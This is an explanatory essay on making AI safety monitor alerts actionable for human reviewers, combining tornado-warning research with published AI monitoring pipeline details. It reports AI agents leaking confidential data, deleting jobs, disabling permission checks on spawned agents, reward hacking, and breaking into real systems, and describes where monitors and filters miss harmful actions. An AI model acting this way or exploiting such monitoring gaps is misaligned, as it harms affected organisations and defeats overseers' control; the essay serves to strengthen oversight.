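# Designing alerts from AI safety monitors so that human reviewers act on them

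## What a monitor's alert is and what must happen before someone acts

An AI safety monitor is an automated system, often a language model, that reads what another AI model does or writes and scores how suspicious it is. When the score passes a set threshold, the monitor flags the item. This flag is internal, and it becomes an alert when the system shows the item to a human reviewer and requests a response. The reviewer can investigate, stop the model, escalate the alert, or dismiss it. Companies use monitors mainly on agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision and produce far more activity than people could read.

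Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the AI company in which a coding agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated classifier blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do next. The agent was apparently just trying to finish the job, and nothing in the incident suggests it was scheming. But the user had to work out from the message that a routine file transfer had nearly become a leak.

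### The held prompt and the queue

Suppose the classifier had left the refusal to the user as well. The upload then waits while a prompt asks for approval, and no data leaves the company until somebody answers. A prompt that holds an action in this way is one of the two settings in which reviewers meet alerts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked with held prompts by default: it asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. (Most of those prompts were not alerts in the strict sense. They appeared for ordinary commands too, without any monitor having found something suspicious.)

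The other setting is a queue of finished transcripts, the records of what an agent read, wrote and did. A monitor scores the transcript after the agent has published the report and the session has ended. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes such a queue for staff use of the model Claude Mythos Preview. Monitors score the traffic, a second-stage filter removes common sources of false positives, and a summarising tool picks out the most concerning actions from the rest. Researchers then read on the order of 50 transcripts a week and escalate where they see the need. Leaks much like the one above turned up there. In the safety report that accompanied the model, Anthropic wrote that in fewer than two in a million of its outputs, Mythos Preview had put confidential information on web pages open to outsiders in order to show it to employees. The company later added blocking measures.

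If nobody answers an approval prompt, the agent sits idle and the report stays private unless someone clicks "approve", whereas if nobody reads the review queue, the report stays public. The person facing the prompt started the task and probably knows whether the report is confidential, but wants to get on with the work. A researcher reading the queue has more time but may not know what the report is. The researcher also sees the alert too late to prevent the leak, and can have the page taken down but cannot recall the copies. Anthropic's update accordingly limits after-the-fact monitoring to catching actions that people can reverse, or whose harm is small next to the value of learning that the model misbehaves.

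### Hits, misses and false alarms

The US National Weather Service classifies outcomes by whether it issued a warning and whether the event occurred. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues) lists the four possible results as hit, miss, false alarm and "all clear". The same categories work for a monitor, though "correct silence" is a plainer name for the last.

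In this example, a coding agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 would do harm. The 10 is invented, but the monitor's error rates are roughly those Anthropic published for Claude Code's classifier. That classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

| | Harmful action | Harmless action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
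| **Alert** | 8 hits | 40 false alarms | 48 |
| **No alert** | 2 misses | 9,950 correct silences | 9,952 |
| **Total** | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all items that are truly harmful, is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Three further ratios come out of the table:

- Precision is hits divided by all alerts: 8 / 48, or about 17%.
- The false alarm ratio is false alarms divided by all alerts: 40 / 48, or about 83%. It always equals one minus precision.
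- The false positive rate is false alarms divided by all harmless items: 40 / 9,990, or about 0.4%.

The same 40 mistakes are 83% of the alerts but only 0.4% of the harmless actions. A developer who runs the monitor over harmless traffic measures the false positive rate and may conclude that the monitor is almost never wrong, while a reviewer sees only the 48 alerts and finds that five out of six are false. Without the base rate, the false positive rate can't be used to predict what share of the reviewer's alerts will be false. If only one of the 10,000 actions were harmful and the monitor caught it, the false positive rate would still be 0.4%, but 40 of the reviewer's 41 alerts would be false.

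Specialists also confuse the two, partly because "false alarm rate" is a common name for the false positive rate and shares the abbreviation FAR with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), writing about weather warnings, defined the "false alarm rate" as the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, which is the false alarm ratio. They corrected this in *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), where they also admitted laying out their two-by-two table the wrong way round. Anyone reading a monitor's false alarm figure should check what the author divided by.

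The table also doesn't show how hard it is to decide which alerts count as false. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touched down in the warned area during the warned period, even if one touched down just outside the area. When Trainor and colleagues asked members of the public to define a false alarm, the answers varied widely. The alert about the leaked report is also hard to classify. The user might not have minded the report being public, or the report might have been confidential and the agent might have meant no harm. Anthropic saw no malicious intent in the transfers that its queue turned up. A team looking for scheming models might count those alerts as false, while a team protecting company data would count them as true. Unless the two teams agree on a rule beforehand, their precision figures measure different things.

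Reviewers can fill in only the top row of the table from their own records. They can't tell a miss from a correct silence, because no alert arrives in either case.

### Compliance and reliance

The ratios describe the monitor, but not how reviewers respond to it. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* divides that response into compliance, which means acting when an alert appears, and reliance, which means assuming that all is well when no alert appears. A pilot with a carburettor-ice warning light complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the light by not thinking about ice while it stays off. The distinction grew out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which participants used a warning system poorly whether or not its information was valid, and their trust in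 it seemed to have two dimensions.

Compliance with alerts and reliance on silence should be kept separate because different errors damage them. False alarms give a reviewer reason to doubt later alerts, and discovered misses give reason to doubt later silences. With the counts above, an alert is right one time in six and a silence is wrong about one time in 5,000. A reviewer who went only by those frequencies would trust the monitor's silence almost completely and act on its alerts reluctantly. That reluctance would be a mistake if a leak is much worse than the time lost to six short checks, as it usually is.

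Anthropic's automatic mode for Claude Code depends heavily on users' reliance on the monitor. The company promotes the mode partly because users can leave an agent running for hours without approving each step. It also recommends that they keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, in effect asking them not to rely on the monitor for those changes.

### The steps between a warning and an action

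Several things have to go right before someone complies with an alert. The fullest account of them comes from research on public warnings of hazards such as floods, tornadoes and chemical leaks. This research is useful to designers of AI alerts because the hazards are rare, most of the warnings are false (Trainor and colleagues give a figure of about three in four for US tornadoes), and social scientists have studied how people respond since the 1950s. The match is far from perfect, because a household may get a few warnings a year and is protecting itself, while a reviewer can get dozens of alerts in a day and is doing a job.

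*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency to explain why people respond differently to the same warning. It describes a process in which people hear the warning, understand it, believe it, see that it concerns them, then decide and respond, confirming the warning along the way. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) gives a more detailed version. A person must first be exposed to the warning, pay attention to it and comprehend it. The person then forms perceptions of the threat, the possible protective actions, and the other parties involved, such as authorities and neighbours, and uses them to answer a series of questions before acting. Together, the two accounts give eight steps: receive, notice, understand, believe, see the matter as one's own concern,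 confirm, decide and act.

People may not receive a warning that has been sent. Mileti and Sorensen caution against assuming that people heard a siren just because it sounded. Lindell and Perry mention Saragosa, Texas, where an English-language radio station broadcast a tornado warning while residents were listening to Spanish-language stations. Similarly, a user who is at lunch may not see the prompt about the report. Claude Code can also run in a mode with no screen to show a prompt on, and there the software ends the process after repeated refusals because it has nobody to ask. In the queue, the second-stage filter may discard the flag before any researcher sees it.

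According to Lindell and Perry, whether people notice a warning that reaches them depends on what they expect, what else needs their attention and how intrusive the warning is. All three factors make a prompt about the public upload easy to miss if it looks like the fifty harmless prompts before it and arrives while the user is thinking about a bug.

Mileti and Sorensen define understanding as the meaning a person attaches to a message, which may differ from what the sender meant. One person who hears "flood" pictures a wall of water, while another pictures wet ankles. Some people take a 50% probability as near certainty and others as unlikely. Lindell and Perry add that specialist terms such as "millirem" and "hypocenter" can also be a problem. A coding agent's prompt can be misunderstood in the same way if it shows only the raw command. A user who does not know that the command creates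 a public page will think it saves a file.

Then the reviewer has to believe the alert. Lindell and Perry phrase the question at this stage as "Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?" and note that people try to go on seeing their surroundings as normal even when the evidence is against it. The leaked report is easy to explain as normal, since the drive was down and the agent found somewhere else to put the file. People can see some other hazards, such as a funnel cloud. Data leaving a network is more like radiation, which Lindell and Perry list among the hazards people can't sense, so the reviewer has little besides the alert to go on.

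Seeing the matter as one's own concern is the step that carries over least directly from households to reviewers. A household has to accept that the flood will reach its own house. A reviewer is rarely the victim, so the step becomes deciding whose job it is to respond. This fits under the model's perceptions of other parties. Lindell and Perry cite research that blamed low rates of earthquake preparation on a belief that the federal government was responsible. Mileti and Sorensen's chapter on organisations is arguably a better guide here than their chapter on the public. Before the dam failure at Buffalo Creek, for instance, the mining company that had created the reservoir did not think it was its job to warn people, and officials got no timely alert. A researcher who finds the public page in the queue could easily assume that the user who ran the agent has already dealt with it, while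 the user assumes that the security team has.

Many people also seek confirmation from a second source before they act, and the user might open the report to see what is in it. They then decide what to do, which Lindell and Perry divide into two questions, what can be done and which option is best. Carrying on as normal is always one of the options. At the held prompt, the user can refuse the upload or stop the agent. The researcher reviewing the queue has a messier choice, with options that include taking the page down, finding out who opened it, replacing any passwords it contained, and telling the owner of the data. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) states that people act more promptly when they know more about the hazard and how to protect against it, which suggests that reviewers should learn these options before they need them.

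*Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* (2018) tested Lindell and Perry's model with telephone surveys of 400 people a year in a community near petrochemical plants. People's views of sheltering indoors and of what others expected of them predicted whether they intended to do it, but their perception of the threat did not. The surveys covered one community and measured only intentions, so they don't show that severity is irrelevant to a reviewer. They are some evidence against an alert that describes the danger at length and leaves the reader to work out the response.

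Acting is a separate step from deciding to act. Mileti and Sorensen describe a family that decides to evacuate and then cannot find the pet. Lindell and Perry describe people without a car or a safe route, and people who put off leaving because they think there is time. At the held prompt, acting is easy because refusing takes one click. In the queue, it may be the hardest step, because the researcher may not have permission to delete the page and the person who does may be asleep.

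Mileti and Sorensen say that the sequence varies between people and that a response does not require every stage, and Lindell and Perry expect few people to follow every step in order. A very credible or powerful source can get immediate compliance without explanation, but most monitors that are wrong five times in six will not have that authority. Without it, Lindell and Perry argue, each stage that a warning fails to address adds ambiguity, and people respond to ambiguity by looking for more information, sometimes until it is too late to act.

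### What eight steps do to the action rate

The action rate is the share of true alerts that lead to the right response in time. If an alert has to pass every step, the action rate is the product of the chances of passing each one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the eight steps succeeds 90% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So a process with no obviously weak step still loses 57% of its true alerts. Perfecting one step raises the action rate only to 48%, and reaching 90% would require nearly 99% at every step. When one step is much worse than the others, fixing it helps much more. With seven steps at 90% and one at 50%, the action rate is 24%, and raising the weak step to 90% nearly doubles it. It is therefore useful to find out where alerts get lost before redesigning anything.

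Multiplying eight 90% pass rates to get 43% assumes that the steps are independent, but they aren't. A tired reviewer who skims the prompt is likely to misunderstand it and skip the confirmation too, so the same alert fails at several steps. With the same pass rates, the action rate could be anywhere from 20%, if every failure affected a different alert, to 90%, if the same tenth of alerts failed at every step. The product is correct only when each rate is the chance of passing a step given that the alert has passed the earlier ones. Some steps are also optional, since a user who refuses the upload without confirming anything has still done the right thing.

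The measured figure for something close to the held prompt is well below 43%. Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one routine permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Eight equal and independent steps would each have to succeed about 78% of the time to produce that result. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had less reason than usual to see the danger as their concern. The dangerous prompt also had the same format as the routine ones, with no sign that a monitor had found anything wrong. A real alert can include such a sign and ought to do better, but the study did not test by how much.

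## Finding where alerts get lost: what AI developers have reported

A designer can't tell from reviewers' records which step loses the most alerts, because those records don't include flags that never reached a reviewer. Instead, the designer can start from harmful actions discovered some other way, such as through the damage they did or a later search, and follow each one through the logs. Anthropic has published enough about its internal monitoring to make this possible for several incidents from 2026.

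### From a model's action to a researcher's screen

Two monitors, both of them language models, check how Anthropic's staff use its agents. The completion-only monitor reads what an agent produces at a single step, including its written reasoning. The prompt-and-completion monitor also reads what came before that step, such as the user's request and the output of earlier commands. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read and the prompt-and-completion monitor 1%. (The 1% had been 0.3% until the company let that monitor reason in writing before it gave a verdict.)

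Both monitors cover only part of the traffic. On the most common agent scaffolds (the software through which a model runs commands and uses tools), the completion-only monitor covers every step with extended reasoning. Elsewhere, it covers 5% of the extended-reasoning steps that show signs of tool use. The prompt-and-completion monitor covers everything the completion-only monitor flags, a 25% sample of the steps in which an agent on a common scaffold uses a tool to act, and much smaller samples of other traffic.

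Sampling 25% of steps can show the monitor more than 25% of the agent's actions, because each sampled step includes the earlier part of the transcript. If a harmful action and the steps after it give the sampler *n* independent chances, the monitor sees the action with probability 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 94% for ten chances. If the harmful action is the agent's last step, the probability is only 25%, unless the completion-only monitor flags it first.

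The second-stage filter then discards 95% of the prompt-and-completion monitor's flags. Since the monitor flags 1% of the items it reads, one item in 2,000 gets through. The summarising tool selects from these about 30 of the roughly 50 transcripts that researchers read each week. If those 30 were everything that survived the filter, the monitor would be reading only 60,000 items a week, which seems far too few for a company whose staff use agents so heavily. The summariser therefore probably drops or merges most of what the filter lets through, so anyone tracing a lost flag should check there too.

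Anthropic's tests give a rough idea of how many harmful actions still reach a researcher. The company took five transcripts of attacks that people had staged in an internal exercise and mixed them into a day of ordinary traffic. The monitor could flag all five, and the second stage surfaced four. With only five cases, the second stage's true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The monitor flagged five of seven transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour from internal use. Multiplying the two rates (5/7 × 4/5) suggests that perhaps 57% of such actions would reach a researcher's screen. This estimate is very rough, but it is the closest to an end-to-end figure that the April tests allow. Anthropic ran no such test on the completion-only monitor's second stage, and it regularly changed the filters without checking how many true flags the changes would remove.

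The company updated this account in its August 2026 Risk Report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The prompt-and-completion monitor now runs on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the main sampling rates are the same and researchers still read about 50 trajectories a week. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds passes through this monitor at some point.

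The update on the filter is more worrying. On thezvi's reading of the August tests, the second-stage filter cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also lost most of the true positives. The April figure of 95% is equivalent to a factor of 20, though the two may not be comparable, since the April figure counts all discarded flags and the August one only the false ones. If thezvi's reading is right, the filter discarded most of the harmful actions the monitor had caught in those two tests before anyone could look at them. As thezvi points out, this matters much less if the losses are random than if they follow a pattern.

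### What follows an alert

When researchers find something strange in the queue, staff report it on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort it deserves. They are more likely to staff an investigation properly if the issue is major, and less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to a serious incident. After investigating, they may undo the action, look for and undo similar ones, patch the security controls or the monitors, and change how the company trains later models.

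Anthropic had not evaluated how well the investigations catch a misaligned model or find effective fixes. It thought they would catch blatant misalignment but might miss subtler cases that lacked clear evidence. A scheming model that was trying not to get caught would presumably misbehave rarely, so a busy team that reasonably gives rare failures low priority could overlook it. A designer can't assume that an alert will lead to action just because a researcher has posted it on Slack.

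### Three ways to lose an alert

Before any investigation starts, the process can fail in three ways: no monitor flags the action, a monitor flags it but the alert reaches no one, or a person sees the alert and dismisses it. Only the last two are problems of alert design. The first requires wider coverage or a better monitor, because better wording or a clearer severity level can't help when there is no alert.

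To find out which failure occurred, a designer can take a known incident and ask these questions in order, stopping at the first "no":

| Question | Record to check | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Did a monitor read the action? | Coverage and sampling logs | No flag |
| Did the suspicion score pass the threshold? | Monitor scores | No flag |
| Did the flag get past the filter and the summariser? | Discarded flags | The flag reached nobody |
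| Did a reviewer open the alert? | Queue history | The flag reached nobody |
| Did the reviewer accept the alert as true? | The decision and the reason for it | A person dismissed the alert |

The company can answer the third question only if it saves the flags its filter discards, and the fifth only if reviewers record why they dismissed an alert.

### The deleted jobs

Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs (computing tasks that staff have running on a shared cluster), apparently by accident. Both times, the monitor flagged the relevant exchanges, but the pipeline failed to surface them to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this likely happened because the second stage concentrated on high-risk pathways, the routes to catastrophe that the company worries about most, such as a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging safety research. Deleting other people's jobs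 by mistake is not one of these pathways, but it clearly goes against what the user wanted, and Anthropic says it would have liked the pipeline to surface it.

So the two stages used different definitions of a problem. In the August description that thezvi quotes, the monitors look for both severe violations of the user's intent and anything that contributes to a risk pathway. A filter that gives most weight to risk pathways will tend to discard violations that don't contribute to one, even when the monitor's confidence is high. The people whose cluster jobs disappeared, or the cluster's administrators, might have been better recipients for those flags than a researcher looking for scheming.

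Anthropic accepts that its monitoring misses some things, but argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, so the pipeline would likely produce evidence eventually. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of reaching a researcher, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of five got through. There would also be about an 18% chance of losing two out of two, so the two deletions could have been lost through bad luck. But Anthropic's explanation is that the filter discarded both for the same reason, in which case a third and a fourth would probably have been lost too. Repetition helps much less when the filter discards a whole category. Still, the pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's deployment, and some instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

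A later deletion looks almost identical but has a different cause. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee, whose AI use the company did not log, giving an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off. These agents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs were missing.

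No monitor read that agent's actions, so none flagged them. Fixing the filter would have helped with only the first two deletions. The missing record also hampered the investigation, and Anthropic believes but cannot confirm that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. The company now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its offline monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

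### The training environments that reviewers let through

People had no chance to make a mistake in either filtered deletion, but they did in the published case from model training. Anthropic trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If an environment has a flaw that lets a model score well without doing the task, the model can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

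Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of all environments before and during training runs. A person decided what to do about each flagged environment. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Of the eight steps between a warning and an action, these alerts failed at the one where the reviewer has to believe the warning, after reviewers had received and noticed them.

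Anthropic gives neither the number of wrong dismissals nor the reason for them. Its other figures suggest that flawed environments were not rare, so it seems doubtful that reviewers dismissed alerts because they had seen too few true ones and come to expect false ones. In April 2026, the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and it reinstated those only after fixing them. At a base rate of 10%, about 96% of the alerts from a monitor with the error rates in the earlier example of 10,000 actions would be correct. The real monitors may have been much less precise, and Anthropic expects to improve their precision by working with the environments' owners.

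Workload seems to me a likelier explanation than the rarity of alerts, because by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

Flaws were also turning up faster than staff could filter or fix them. A reviewer with a long backlog is tempted to accept an innocent explanation and move on.

Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should help if reviewers were dismissing alerts too casually. If they were dismissing alerts because they could not keep up, stricter criteria will mostly lengthen the queue unless there are also more reviewers or fewer false alarms.

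An experiment in the same post gives some idea of the harm that wrongly dismissing an alert could do. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside infrastructure and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's production models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment suggests that the alerts were not trivial, but because it concentrated these environments in training, it does not show how much harm a few wrongly dismissed alerts did in a normal training run.

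### The incidents that nobody was looking for

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. In several exercises in 2026, a misconfiguration left a testing partner's environment connected to the internet, and Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

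Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three known incidents to April. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July and by the next day had identified all three incidents among 141,006 runs. Almost all of the delay of up to three months therefore came before anyone searched the transcripts. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either.

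The July search also missed an incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

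These were failures to flag. In April Anthropic had already stated that its offline pipeline did not cover most evaluations, and in August Anthropic named evaluations, especially those run by third parties, as what its work on monitoring had missed. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the most part it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places the incidents in the internal traffic that the pipeline samples at 0.2%, which does not fit Anthropic's own account.)

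Wider coverage would have solved most of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents. Its new live monitors, which block an action before alerting a person, reliably caught the behaviour. Its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. That monitor would not have alerted a reviewer even if it had covered the exercise.

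The timing of an alert would also have mattered. The runs in question lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live alert might have given a person hours to stop the model. An alert from a weekly queue would have come after the break-in, but still months before it was actually discovered.

The incidents weaken any argument based on an absence of alerts. thezvi makes this point against the August Risk Report, which relies partly on the idea that Anthropic would have noticed if its models were seriously misbehaving. The company did not notice these break-ins until another company's disclosure prompted it to look. A lack of alerts is good evidence only about the traffic that monitors read while they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case in which classifiers were off for eleven months.

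### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published figures for a similar system that monitors its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

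That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 trajectories, or about 46 alerts a week. Anthropic's researchers read close to the same number, 50 trajectories a week. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that both companies have kept human review to a volume that a small team can manage. Many of OpenAI's alerts came from deliberate testing by its own staff, so there were even fewer real cases.

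OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that people might have missed. Employees' reports are the right place to start looking for misses because they do not depend on the monitor. But employees mostly report what is obvious enough to notice, and a monitor could catch all of that while missing subtler behaviour. The comparison also checks only whether the monitor raised a flag, not whether anyone saw it. Anthropic's monitor would have passed the same test, because it flagged both of the job deletions that its researchers never saw.

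## What tornado and hurricane warnings show about false alarms

If five in six of a monitor's alerts are false, its designer will worry that reviewers will learn to ignore them. Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Much of the evidence comes from weather warnings, because the US National Weather Service records which of its warnings came true and social scientists have asked the people who received them what they did. The evidence that false alarms reduce response is mixed.

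The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory and described the work in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Experimenters told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again. The volunteers showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. But people can be less afraid and still take shelter, so these experiments did not show whether false alarms change what people do.

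### Thirty years of US tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and that share has changed little while other measures of performance have changed a lot. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) covers 1986 to 2016. In 1986, forecasters warned of about a quarter of tornadoes before touchdown. By the early 2000s, they warned of about 70%, while the false alarm ratio fell slowly.

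Some of that gain came from forecasters getting better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones, probably because of a new radar network in the early 1990s. In the late 1990s, forecasters also began to warn on weaker evidence. This caught many more tornadoes but hardly changed the false alarm ratio.

In 2012 tornado forecasters tried to reduce false alarms. A tornado had devastated Joplin, Missouri, the year before, and people in the field were calling for fewer false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, meteorologist Harold Brooks considers one key reason for the change to be a survey that found frequent sirens had left many residents "desensitized or complacent". Between 2011 and 2015 the false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, and the share of tornadoes detected fell from 75% to 58%.

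Brooks and Correia concluded that forecasters had become no better or worse at recognising tornadoes but had raised their threshold for issuing warnings. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not come under the same pressure, changed little or not at all in 2012. The average notice before a tornado also fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6, partly because forecasters started issuing shorter warnings.

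The 3-point drop in the false alarm ratio understates how many false alarms forecasters avoided by accepting a 17-point drop in detection. For every 100 tornadoes, assuming one correct warning for each one detected, forecasters would issue 75 correct warnings and about 203 false ones at the 2011 rates. At the 2015 rates, they would issue 58 correct warnings and about 135 false ones. They would avoid a third of the false alarms but miss one more tornado for every four false alarms avoided. The ratio changes little because the number of correct warnings also falls.

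Detection fell most for the weakest tornadoes, so the decline was less harmful than it looks. Whether the change saved lives also depends on how much more readily people responded to the remaining warnings.

### Evidence that false alarms reduce response

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression to compare tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's intensity and how far in advance the warning came. They estimated that where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, an otherwise similar tornado would cause 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

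The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. They could not observe anyone ignoring a warning, so they inferred it from the casualties.

Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly by telephoning 804 people within a few weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asking what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm ratio over three years. For each additional percentage point in that ratio, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 2% lower, and the odds of sheltering were about 5% lower. Over ten points, that compounds to 18% lower odds of acting and 39% lower odds of sheltering, so someone with a 50% chance of sheltering would drop to about 38%.

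There are good reasons to doubt that it is so large. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and 31% of the people interviewed were over 65, compared with 13% of residents in those counties. A more serious problem is that everyone interviewed after the same event lived in the same county and so had the same false alarm ratio. The comparison therefore rests on 17 events rather than 804 independent cases.

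The events also ranged from warnings with no tornado to tornadoes in the second-highest strength category. Trainor and colleagues adjusted for family plans, children, trust in forecasters and several other factors, but not for the strength of the storm. If the violent tornadoes happened to strike counties with low false alarm ratios, more people there would have sheltered because the storms were stronger. The researchers urged "significant caution" about this result.

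In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey to study why false alarms might matter. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared the answers with the official archives and found that people's impressions of accuracy partly followed the real record where they lived, and partly depended on their knowledge and demographic characteristics.

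Both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust. This complicates the division between compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance (assuming that no warning means no danger), in which misses mostly damage reliance. If a missed tornado also makes people less willing to act on the next warning, a forecaster who raises the warning threshold to protect the system's credibility will lose some of that credibility through additional misses.

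### Evidence that the effect is small

The largest of these surveys found no sign that a high false alarm ratio makes people complacent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents lived in counties where 87% to 88% of tornado warnings had been false over the previous five years. Respondents estimated the ratio at about 39%, and their estimates did not correlate with their county's record. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking action.

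The published standard errors suggest that the actual false alarm ratios varied enough to detect a large effect, even though about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. In the first pair of surveys, the 95% confidence interval for a ten-point higher ratio runs from 3% lower odds of taking action to 15% higher. In the second pair, it runs from 6% lower to 13% higher. The 18% fall implied by Trainor and colleagues' estimate is well outside both ranges, so the two studies do disagree.

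The study could still have missed a smaller effect. Respondents were recalling a past tornado, and their county's false alarm ratio from 2011 to 2016 may not reflect the warnings they had received before that tornado.

Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action. Taking action may make false alarms seem more common, because people who sheltered unnecessarily probably remember the false alarm better than people who didn't shelter. This explanation is more plausible than false alarms encouraging people to shelter.

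The survey also asked how people expected to behave after a false alarm, and many gave answers that partly conflicted. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, 44% that they would be more critical of them, and 55% that they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. For most of these people, the harm from a false alarm would be a slower response to later warnings. A slower response is acceptable when a user is facing a held prompt, because the agent waits, but not when someone is trying to stop an agent that is already deleting files.

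Hurricanes allow a different kind of test because the same people may have to decide whether to evacuate twice in one season. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports a study, carried out with Susan Cutter, that interviewed 271 people in two South Carolina towns less than two weeks after Fran. More of them left for Fran (60%) than for Bertha (42%), although the evacuation for Bertha had proved unnecessary, and 76% made the same choice both times.

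Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase doesn't show that false alarms do no harm. Respondents' answers about future storms are more informative. About a fifth said they would not leave next time. Most of them thought their homes were safe, and only a few gave the recent false alarms as a reason. Of those who planned to stay, 81% had also stayed for both Bertha and Fran, so an unnecessary evacuation can't have discouraged them.

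Dow reported a significant loss of credibility for officials, which the evacuation figures don't show, although the survey had no measurement from before the storms. Between 15% and 18% of people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, against 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Among those who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned official orders. People still evacuated, but they relied on their own judgment of the storm's track and strength. They could do this only because they could see the underlying data. Reviewers can also judge for themselves if an alert includes the relevant part of the transcript, but not if it gives only a suspicion score.

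### An experiment that changed the false alarm rate

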